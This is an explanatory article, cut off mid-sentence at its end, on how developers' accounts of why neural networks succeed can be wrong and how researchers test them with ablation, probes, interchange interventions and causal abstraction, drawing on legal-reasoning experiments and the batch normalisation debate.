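# Explaining neural network success when internal representations diverge from developers' accounts

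## What does it mean for a network to succeed for reasons its developers did not give?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small calculations, with settings learned from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. Developers usually publish an explanation of their network's success together with its results. They may write that a certain component does the planning, or that certain intermediate numbers stand for distances. The developers' account is this explanation of what the parts do and what the intermediate numbers stand for. The account can be wrong even when the results are real, in which case the success needs another explanation.

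### Layers, weights and training

The units of a network, its nodes, sit in layers. The input layer holds the data: for a benefit claim, say, the claimant's age and savings. Each node in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed curve:

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ji}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is the bias, and $f$ is often an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The result, $h_j$, is the node's activation. It is an input to the next layer, and this continues up to the output layer, whose activation is the answer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Their activations are intermediate states, and so are the steps a language model writes before its final answer.

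Before training the weights are random, and the answers are worthless. Developers run the network on examples whose right answers they know and compute a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs depart from those answers. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly, and moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

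where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many such steps the loss is usually low. But a network with enough weights can simply memorise its examples, so developers hold some back and report accuracy on these held-out cases. Held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases. An out-of-distribution test draws on a different source, and a network can do well on held-out cases and badly there.

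In this procedure, the intermediate states affect the loss only through the output they lead to, so two networks with quite different hidden activations get the same loss whenever their answers agree. If age and savings rise together in the training data, a network that tracks savings may score as well as one that tracks age. Developers can remove some of this freedom by supervising an intermediate state, for instance by adding a second term to the loss that compares one hidden node with the claimant's true age. That ties the node to age on the training cases, but the next layer may still give the node no weight.

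### Four claims in one account

A developers' account usually bundles together several claims that can fail separately. Suppose a firm builds a network that predicts taxi journey times, with a "route module" whose output numbers, according to the firm, stand for road distance. The firm is then claiming that:

- the system performs well, which is false if the test journeys were copies of training journeys and the predictions for new ones are far off;
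- a named part causes the performance, which is false if engineers swap the route module for a plain layer and the predictions stay as good;
- an intermediate state carries a named content, which is false if the module's numbers track traffic lights and contain nothing about miles;
- later computation uses that content, which is false if the numbers do contain the distance but altering it leaves the predicted time unchanged.

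Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. Ablation, the removal or replacement of a part, can show that the route module matters without showing what its numbers stand for. Researchers look for content with probes, small models trained to read a quantity from the intermediate states. They then use interventions, which change a state during a run, to test whether the network uses that quantity. A state that stands for something is a representation. An account is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produces the output, and a mismatch between the account and that computation is a divergence.

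### A welfare benefit with six conditions

An early and unusually clean divergence comes from law. Advocates of neural networks had answered the charge that their systems gave no reasons by proposing that one could recover the reasons from the trained weights. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, put this to the test on an invented problem, so that he would know the right reasons in advance. A fictional benefit pays pensioners' costs for visiting a spouse in hospital, and a claimant must meet all of these conditions:

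1. be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 cases. In each case, 12 inputs determined the correct answer and another 52 were irrelevant. On 2,000 held-out cases, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

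He then built test cases that met every condition except the one under study. When he varied age from 0 to 100, the networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 ("entitled") even for very low ages. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but its age thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between the sexes instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied distance, the output of all three networks stayed near 1.

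The explanation for 99% lies in how he generated the data. Half the training cases were eligible. The 1,200 ineligible ones fell into six groups of 200, each built to break one particular condition, and the program filled in the remaining values at random. A claimant built to be too young would therefore often turn out to be unmarried or abroad as well. Bench-Capon supposed that a random case breaks any given condition half the time. A network that checks only $k$ of the six conditions then lets through

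$$\frac{200\,(6-k)}{2^{k}}$$

ineligible cases, because $200(6-k)$ of them target an unchecked condition and each has a $1/2^k$ chance of passing all the checks. For $k=4$ that makes 25 mistakes in 2,400, or about 98.95% correct, very near the scores he observed.

Bench-Capon confirmed the diagnosis by testing the networks on cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. He also retrained the networks on cases of this kind. The deepest never got much above 80%, but the other two reached about 98% on the single-failure test. Their response to age also improved, though the threshold still came 15 years early for both sexes. On the original test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% both before and after retraining, so the fault and the improvement were both invisible in that score. He wrote that "success is no guide as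 to the correctness of the rationale", and he could see the fault only because he had written the rules himself.

### The replications

To test whether this was an artefact of old software and little data, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, rebuilt the experiment with current tools, ran it 50 times, and added training sets of 50,000 cases. They also measured accuracy on dedicated age and distance tests, where answering "eligible" every time would score 42.5% and 50% respectively. Networks with one hidden layer had the following mean percentage accuracies.

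| Training cases | Regular test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, one or more conditions broken | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400, exactly one broken | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.4 | 85.77 |
| 50,000, one or more broken | 99.8 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000, exactly one broken | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Training on twenty times as much data of the original kind raised the regular score to 99.8%, but the network still mostly failed to learn the age and distance conditions. Changing which cases went into the training set helped far more.

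The figures also suggest that Bench-Capon's explanation was slightly too simple. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would get 83.3% on the single-failure test, since it would be right about all the eligible cases and two thirds of the rest. His networks scored well below that. In *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis from Groningen, Rijsbosch tested all six conditions separately and found none fully learned. Accuracy ranged from about 50% on distance to between 84% and 89% on marriage and residence, with 77% on contributions. Yet the same networks scored over 98% on the regular test. In *The XAI Paradox*, Steging, Schomaker and Verheij say such networks learn a "confounding structure" that maps input to output accurately without matching the individual conditions. The networks may be adding up partial evidence, though none of these experiments tests this directly.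 An ineligible case in the original data fails about four conditions on average, so a weak response to each can be enough to reject it.

Lack of capacity is not a good explanation. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to only the age and distance conditions and dropped the irrelevant inputs, networks with the same hidden layers learned both conditions almost perfectly. The irrelevant inputs were not the whole problem either. When Rijsbosch removed them from the full problem, accuracy on the single-failure test stayed at around 85%. Other learning methods have missed different conditions. Steging, Renooij and colleagues report in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* that one rule-learning algorithm produced an accurate theory of the same benefit that did not mention contributions. Data of this kind evidently allow several incomplete solutions.

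Steging and colleagues found a similar result with a real body of law. Their formalisation of Dutch tort law has 1,024 possible cases, and networks trained on about a third of them classified at least 96% of the full set correctly. One condition for liability is that the act can be imputed to the person. Where only that condition failed, the correct output was 0, but the networks' mean output was 0.875. Just 16 of the 1,024 cases depend on imputability alone, so ignoring it barely reduces accuracy.

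Standard explanation software does not reliably expose the fault. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP, a method that scores how much each input influences the output, to the benefit networks. For the small training set, SHAP correctly showed patient type and distance as unimportant. For the set of 50,000, it rated both as highly influential. Both inputs did affect the network's answers, but not in the way the condition requires, and the network got only 64% of the distance cases right.

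It is unclear how far these results apply to real case files. Steging and colleagues consider the data in which claims fail several conditions more realistic. Bench-Capon leaned the other way, reasoning that people seldom claim a benefit unless they nearly qualify, so real refusals would mostly involve only one or two failed conditions. He did not think the argument conclusive, and neither side offers data from real claims.

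### How well researchers explain their own results

Bench-Capon knew the rules, but for most networks nobody does, so readers depend on what the developers write. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) identified two common faults in this writing. Authors present speculation as explanation, and other authors then repeat it as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is batch normalisation, a widely used training technique. Authors also misidentify the source of their gains by proposing several changes at once without ablations, which leaves readers to suppose that every change was necessary. In one case that Lipton and Steinhardt cite, Melis and colleagues found that a series of improvements in language modelling came from better tuning of training settings rather than from the new architectures that their inventors had credited. With equal tuning,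 a barely modified design from 1997 performed best.

Lipton and Steinhardt are writing about their own field, with examples picked to make a point, and they don't estimate how common the faults are. They disclaim a balanced view and include their own papers among the offenders. They also concede that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can take too many resources. They give the example of the 2012 paper that made deep networks dominant in image recognition, which introduced several techniques without ablations. Some of those techniques later proved unnecessary, but waiting for the experiments might not have been worth it. That seems right as a defence of publishing early, though it still leaves the published explanation untested.

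### Explaining the network and explaining the world

It is easy to confuse why a network succeeds with why the world is as the network predicts. Take a network that forecasts the tide at a harbour from the date and hour. An explanation of the network would describe how its weights reproduce certain regular cycles, while an explanation of the tide would cite the gravity of the Moon and the Sun. An engineer could have a complete explanation of the network without knowing any physics, and a physicist could explain the tide without knowing what happens in the hidden layers.

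Bench-Capon hoped to derive the rules of the benefit from a network, so he trained one in reverse, from the outcome to the inputs, to see which inputs stood out. Marriage, residence, capital and contributions stood out clearly. But two of the meaningless inputs ranked above sex, and neither distance nor patient type was in the top twelve. Anyone who treated that list as the law would have been wrong, however accurate the network was.

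The questions are connected at one point. To explain why his first networks scored 99%, we have to cite facts about the weights and also the fact that ineligible claimants tended to break several conditions at once. That explanation takes the fact about claimants as given. Why the cases had this pattern is a question about the world, which here was a short program that filled in the remaining values at random.

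## How can a developers' account be tested?

Suppose a network receives three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their total. Its developers say that one component, the pair module, computes $s = a + b$, and that a later layer adds $c$. The network gives the right answer for all 1,000 possible inputs, but it would also do so if it added $b$ and $c$ first or had memorised the answers. Researchers have several ways to tell these possibilities apart, though each can give misleading results.

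### Training a rival network

Ablation can help test the claim that the pair module causes the performance. In the quickest version, engineers delete the module from the trained network, or fix its output at a constant, and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall shows that this network relied on something that passed through the module. It doesn't show that the design needs the module, because the other layers had no chance to learn to do without it. To test that, engineers have to train a second network from scratch without the module.

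The second network also has to be the right size. Removing a module removes weights and calculations, and a smaller network may do worse whatever the module did. A fair comparison therefore replaces the module with an ordinary block that has as many weights and uses as many arithmetic operations per answer. Both need to be matched because a module that sends its data through the same 10,000 weights eight times has as many weights as an ordinary layer that uses them once, but does eight times the computation. Developers who match only the weights may credit their special design with a gain that any eight-pass block would bring. Tuning has to match too, as Melis and colleagues showed in their comparison of language models.

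If the matched network without the module performs equally well, the module isn't needed for that performance. It may still form $s$ as the developers say, so ablation can refute their explanation of the performance without refuting their description of the module.

Training on deliberately wrong intermediate steps is a similar comparison that tests whether the content of the steps matters. Suppose the developers train the network to write the sub-result $s$ before the total, so that for (2, 3, 4) it writes 5 and then 9, and they attribute its accuracy to $s$ being correct. A critic can train a twin on the same problems and totals, but replace each $s$ with one from another problem. If the twin's totals are just as accurate, the accuracy did not depend on correct steps. Researchers have done this with models that write out search traces, swapping the traces between problems.

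The kind of error matters because some wrong steps are as informative as the right ones. If every written step is too high by 3, the network can learn to subtract 3. Shuffling steps between problems removes that information. Even then, the result shows what the task requires but doesn't establish what the original network does, since the original may use its correct steps while the twin has learned to disregard its useless ones. Both networks also get some extra computation from writing a number before they answer. A third network that writes a meaningless symbol there would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone.

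### Reading the intermediate state

A probe can help test the claim that the module's output carries $s$. But the probe is also trained, so if the module only passes $a$ and $b$ along, a flexible probe can learn to add them and predict $s$ perfectly, even though the network has not yet added them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, for parts of speech such as noun or verb, with 45 possible tags. They then built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with such tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between the two scores:

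$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 nodes scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Judged on the real task alone, the two would have seemed equally good evidence. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 nodes raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer simply makes the word easier to recognise.

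A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes the property, and low selectivity to leave the question open. That seems to put too much trust in selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, yet an earlier experiment in the same study had suggested the opposite ranking. The study traces the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. But a representation that makes words easy to recognise also makes their random labels easy to learn.

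The control also has to test for the specific shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would produce the right answer when patched into a language model. States from early in a chain of reasoning produced it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

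Controls of this kind cannot show that the network uses the information a probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no influence on the output.

### Removing what a probe found

If a network uses a piece of information, deleting that information should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a language model trained to predict masked words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in BERT's activations that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any deletion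 might reduce accuracy, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, intact (%) | After random deletion (%) | After targeted deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
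| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

For coarse parts of speech, the targeted deletion lowered prediction accuracy by over 30 points and the random control by under five, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. The control is much less helpful for dependencies, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations wrecks the model whichever ones they are. A probe could identify phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the task.

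They suggest that BERT may have used the phrase information in earlier layers. The finding also covers only runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When they masked the word, as in BERT's own training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT probably makes a little use of this information when the word is masked.

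Deleting one property without removing others is difficult. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last stage. Accuracy largely recovered for most properties but reached only 73.78% for dependencies, so the procedure had removed other information as well. In the adding network, $s$ is so closely tied to $a$ and $b$ that deleting it would damage them too. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

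### Swapping states between runs

An interchange intervention gives the network a specific different value by replacing a state in one run with the same state from another run. Geiger and colleagues introduce the technique with a network that adds three numbers, and the pair module can also illustrate it. In the first run, the input is (2, 3, 4), so $s$ is 5 and the total is 9. In the second, the input is (6, 1, 5), so $s$ is 7 and the total is 12. The researcher then repeats the first run, replaces the module's output with its output from the second run, and runs the later layers.

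If the developers are right, the later layers receive 7, add the 4 from the first run, and output 11. An output of 9 means that the later layers did not use the state. An output of 12 means that the state carried the second run's final total, so the module had settled the whole answer. These two runs happen to separate every simple possibility:

| What the later layers take from the second run | Output |
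|---|---|
| nothing | 9 |
| $a$ only | 13 |
| $b$ only | 7 |
| $c$ only | 10 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 11 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 14 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 8 |
| all three | 12 |

This test works only if $s$ differs between the two runs. If the second input had been (1, 4, 5), $s$ would have been 5 in both runs, and the developers' prediction would have been 9, the same as for an unused state.

An output of 11 is still ambiguous, because a state that held 6 and 1 separately, for a later layer to add, would also give 11. To test whether the module has already done the addition, the researcher can swap parts of its output. If swapping some part gives 13, the network still holds $a$ on its own. The researcher can also compare the states for pairs with the same sum, such as (6, 1) and (5, 2).

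One swap proves little, so researchers run many and report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the account's prediction. For $N$ swaps here,

$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = a'_i + b'_i + c_i\big]$$

where $c_i$ comes from the original run, $a'_i$ and $b'_i$ come from the run that supplies the state, $\hat{y}_i$ is the output after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. The score has a floor above zero. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, so a network that never uses the state would score 6.7%. A state that carries the final total would score 10%, since the two runs share the same $c$ that often. Where a task has only two possible answers, the floor can be about 50%.

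If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a matching test works for $c$, then the developers' two-step sum is what Geiger and colleagues call a causal abstraction of the network. Every change to a variable in the simple account has a counterpart in the network with the same effect on the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, later showed that ablation, concept removal and activation patching all fit within this framework. The framework also makes precise the distinction that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps to match, which is close to how this section has used "faithfulness" so far. The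 account "it adds three numbers" is behaviourally faithful to the adding network however the network works inside.

The 2021 work also applied swaps to a harder task, in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT-based network scored 88.5% on the test set, and a network of an older type scored 46.3%. Swaps indicated that the BERT-based network partly followed the tree-shaped logic that had generated the correct answers, so the natural explanation of its success held up in part. They revealed no such structure in the weaker network. Developers can also use swaps during training to push a network towards a chosen structure, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

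### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the output after the swap is 9. The developers can still offer several defences, and all of them have some merit.

The network may hold a second copy of $s$ elsewhere and use that copy to produce its answer. Swapping both copies together would then give 11. If the network averages two copies, swapping one gives 10, which is also the result for a state that carries $c$. Only a larger set of swaps can distinguish averaging from a state that carries $c$.

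Or the researcher may have decoded the state wrongly. A network can spread $s$ over 40 nodes that also serve other functions, and swapping the node that correlates best with $s$ may then have no effect. In that case the account would be right about what the state represents and how the network uses it, and wrong at most about where it is located.

A prediction can also fail because the swap damages the computation. Swapping mixes states from two runs, and the later layers may never have received such a mixture in training. For example, the network might form $s$ as claimed but compute separately, directly from the input, whether the total will reach 10. For (2, 3, 4) this second signal is "no". If the swap changes the total to 11, the units digit is right, but the tens digit follows the old signal, and the network outputs 01. The score counts this as a failure even though the network did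 use $s$. Ablation and deletion can cause similar damage, which can make an unimportant state look essential.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe a dispute over whether interventions can activate pathways that are inactive in normal runs. If they can, a swap may give 11 by a route the network does not normally use.

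### Can a flexible enough search find any structure?

To address the problem of wrong decoding, researchers search for an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, a few of which are supposed to hold $s$. They apply $\phi$ to the activations from both runs, swap only those few numbers, and apply the inverse, $\phi^{-1}$, to get back to activations. The standard method, distributed alignment search, adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the account predicts. It normally allows only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations.

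The method thus tunes the map towards the result that is supposed to be the evidence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if there is no limit on the map. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under these assumptions:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
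2. no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
3. in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough nodes, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
5. the network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps of states that real inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers use. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some settings.

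The adding network gives an idea of why the theorem holds. Suppose the module passes all three digits along without adding any of them. By the second assumption, every input has its own pattern of activations, so a map can attach the label "7" to the pattern for (6, 1, 5). After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the combination "7, with the rest from (2, 3, 4)" back into activations. It can return any pattern that leads to the output 11, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Every swap then comes out as the developers predicted, even though the addition takes place in the map and not in the module.

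Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps, which a proof that they exist does not show. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of short lists of numbers. The correct output was "true" if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables sit earlier. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. On this task, which has only two possible answers, the most flexible map reached over 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

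The results for language models are harder to dismiss. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The hypothetical algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million weights learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves its task.

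The searches failed for one candidate algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first list and works from the copy. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information seemed to be present. In practice, then, a flexible search can find a great deal of structure that the network does not use, but it can't find every structure a researcher might propose.

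### Many accounts of one network

Méloux and colleagues found a related problem without using elaborate maps. They trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one network, with two hidden layers of three nodes, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its nodes as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each fit. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

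As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. The second criterion seems too strict, because a network can hold two copies of a quantity, and then both placements are correct. The 85 subnetworks may partly reflect such redundancy. If so, they also show how easily ablating a single part could leave the output unchanged. Two different algorithms that both get perfect scores are harder to explain away. XOR has only four input combinations (plus some noise in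 these experiments), which constrains an explanation very little. The count falls with more gates, which fits that reading. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

Whether it matters that a rival algorithm fits equally well depends on what the account is for. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. Developers who say why their network succeeds are claiming more, and perfect interchange accuracy does not show that the network uses their algorithm if the rival fits just as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every network has a single correct explanation in its internal computations. Even if they are right, the usual scores do not always identify it.

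### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This makes them look much more trustworthy than the eight-layer map. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on the task, so even they may contribute some of the answer. There is also evidence that networks encode some quantities non-linearly, and a linear search would miss these. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Developers can help by stating in advance where $s$ sits and in what form. The critic then has much less to search for, and a failure is stronger evidence against their account.

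Another safeguard is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map scores 100% on both networks, as the flexible maps did on the sentence task, the score isn't evidence of what training produced. The difference between the two scores is an imperfect measure, however, since some small language models had lower interchange accuracy after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to use.

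A map should also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with entirely new names, interchange accuracy was low. The same kind of map had passed on new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out cases were too easy a test. For the adding network, a researcher could withhold some pairs of $a$ and $b$ from the search and test the map on them. This would catch a map that had memorised the sums but not one that had learned to add, so the comparison with random weights would still be necessary.

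### Strong signals and weak ones

All these methods need a candidate to test, and researchers often choose it by looking for strong patterns in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue in *Representation biases* (2025) that this favours some features over others that matter just as much. In one of their examples, a network was trained to output two yes-or-no features of an input. One was easy to compute from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was highly non-linear. The network got both right on every held-out case, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

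A researcher who plotted the main directions of variation would see clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were similarly misleading. A network that computed both features looked very much like one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. This happens partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two. Hard features can also be encoded in several ways that are not equivalent, and a network that mixes these encodings spreads the signal over many weak directions.

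Critics of a developers' account may conclude that a difficult intermediate quantity is absent when its signal is only faint, while developers may attribute all of the network's success to a prominent signal. Interventions only partly help, because researchers usually choose their targets with the same biased tools. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also hide another's contribution, making the first look like the only one.

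Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state plays a role in the calculation, but someone probing these states without the key would find nothing simple to read. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar practical limits may push real networks towards more readable states. They mainly recommend characterising the network's behaviour completely and checking how much of it the known features explain. This works well in the two-feature network, because changing the easy feature would leave the other answer unchanged and show that the account was incomplete. As they acknowledge, the check is much harder with many more inputs and outputs.

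## Do successful methods work for the reasons their inventors gave?

Researchers can use a probe or a swap to test what one state does in one network. The inventors of a general method usually make a broader claim about why networks built or trained with it do better than others. The benefit they credit for the improvement tends to occur together with the method, so a critic has to separate the two, for instance by keeping the method and removing the benefit.

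### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation is a calculation that developers insert between the layers of a network to make training faster. Training normally proceeds in mini-batches, small groups of examples that each supply one step of gradient descent. Take one node and its values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the $m$ examples in a mini-batch. Batch normalisation replaces them with

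$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $m$ values and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which let the network restore a different scale and centre where that helps. If a node produces 1, 1, 5 and 5 for four examples, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2, and the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a change in the earlier layers moved the node's values to 11, 11, 15 and 15, the normalised values would be the same.

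Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization as a remedy for what they called internal covariate shift. Each training step changes the early layers, which changes the distribution of inputs to later layers. A layer that has adapted to inputs centred on 3 must adapt again when they centre on 13. With S-shaped activation curves, large inputs also fall on the flat ends of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero and learning stalls. Fixing the mean and variance of the inputs should reduce both problems.

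Batch normalization worked. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to Inception, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and counted the training steps the modified network needed to match the original's best accuracy of 72.2%.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% (millions) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 | 72.2 |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 | 72.7 |
| Also learning rate × 5 and other changes | 2.1 | 73.0 |
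| Also learning rate × 30 and other changes | 2.7 | 74.8 |

The well-known claim that batch normalisation lets a network train in 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row, where Ioffe and Szegedy had also removed dropout, weakened the penalty on large weights and made four further changes. Batch normalisation alone made training about 2.3 times faster. But it also made the higher learning rates (the step sizes of gradient descent) possible, since the original network's weights overflowed when Ioffe and Szegedy raised its learning rate fivefold.

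Ioffe and Szegedy's evidence for their explanation is much weaker. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they tracked the inputs to one typical node over 50,000 training steps. The distribution of inputs shifted considerably in the plain network and much less in the normalised one, which was also more accurate. This doesn't show that the steadier inputs caused the higher accuracy, because batch normalisation could have produced both independently. Ioffe and Szegedy also wrote that they had verified that reducing the shift lets deep networks train with S-shaped activation functions. In that experiment, the normalised Inception network reached 69.8% accuracy and the plain one never beat chance. But the experiment compared networks with and without the whole method, which changes more than the shift. Lipton and Steinhardt also object that the explanation is imprecise, since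 Ioffe and Szegedy never specify how to measure the change in a distribution.

### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested batch normalisation with the distribution shift restored. They trained VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Test accuracy was 83% with batch normalisation and 80% without. In a third network, they added random noise to every activation straight after normalisation. They drew a new non-zero mean and spread for the noise at every training step, so the next layer kept receiving a different distribution.

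The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one, even though its layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Normalisation therefore kept nearly all of its benefit even when layer inputs were unstable. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the plain network, it failed to train at all.

Defenders of the 2015 account could argue from that last result that batch normalisation does help networks cope with shifting inputs, since it protected the network from noise that is evidently harmful at this size. They would be conceding the main point, though, because Ioffe and Szegedy had said that batch normalisation helps by making the inputs stable, and here it helped without doing so. Defenders could also object that random noise differs from the drift in ordinary training, which may continue in one direction for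 many steps.

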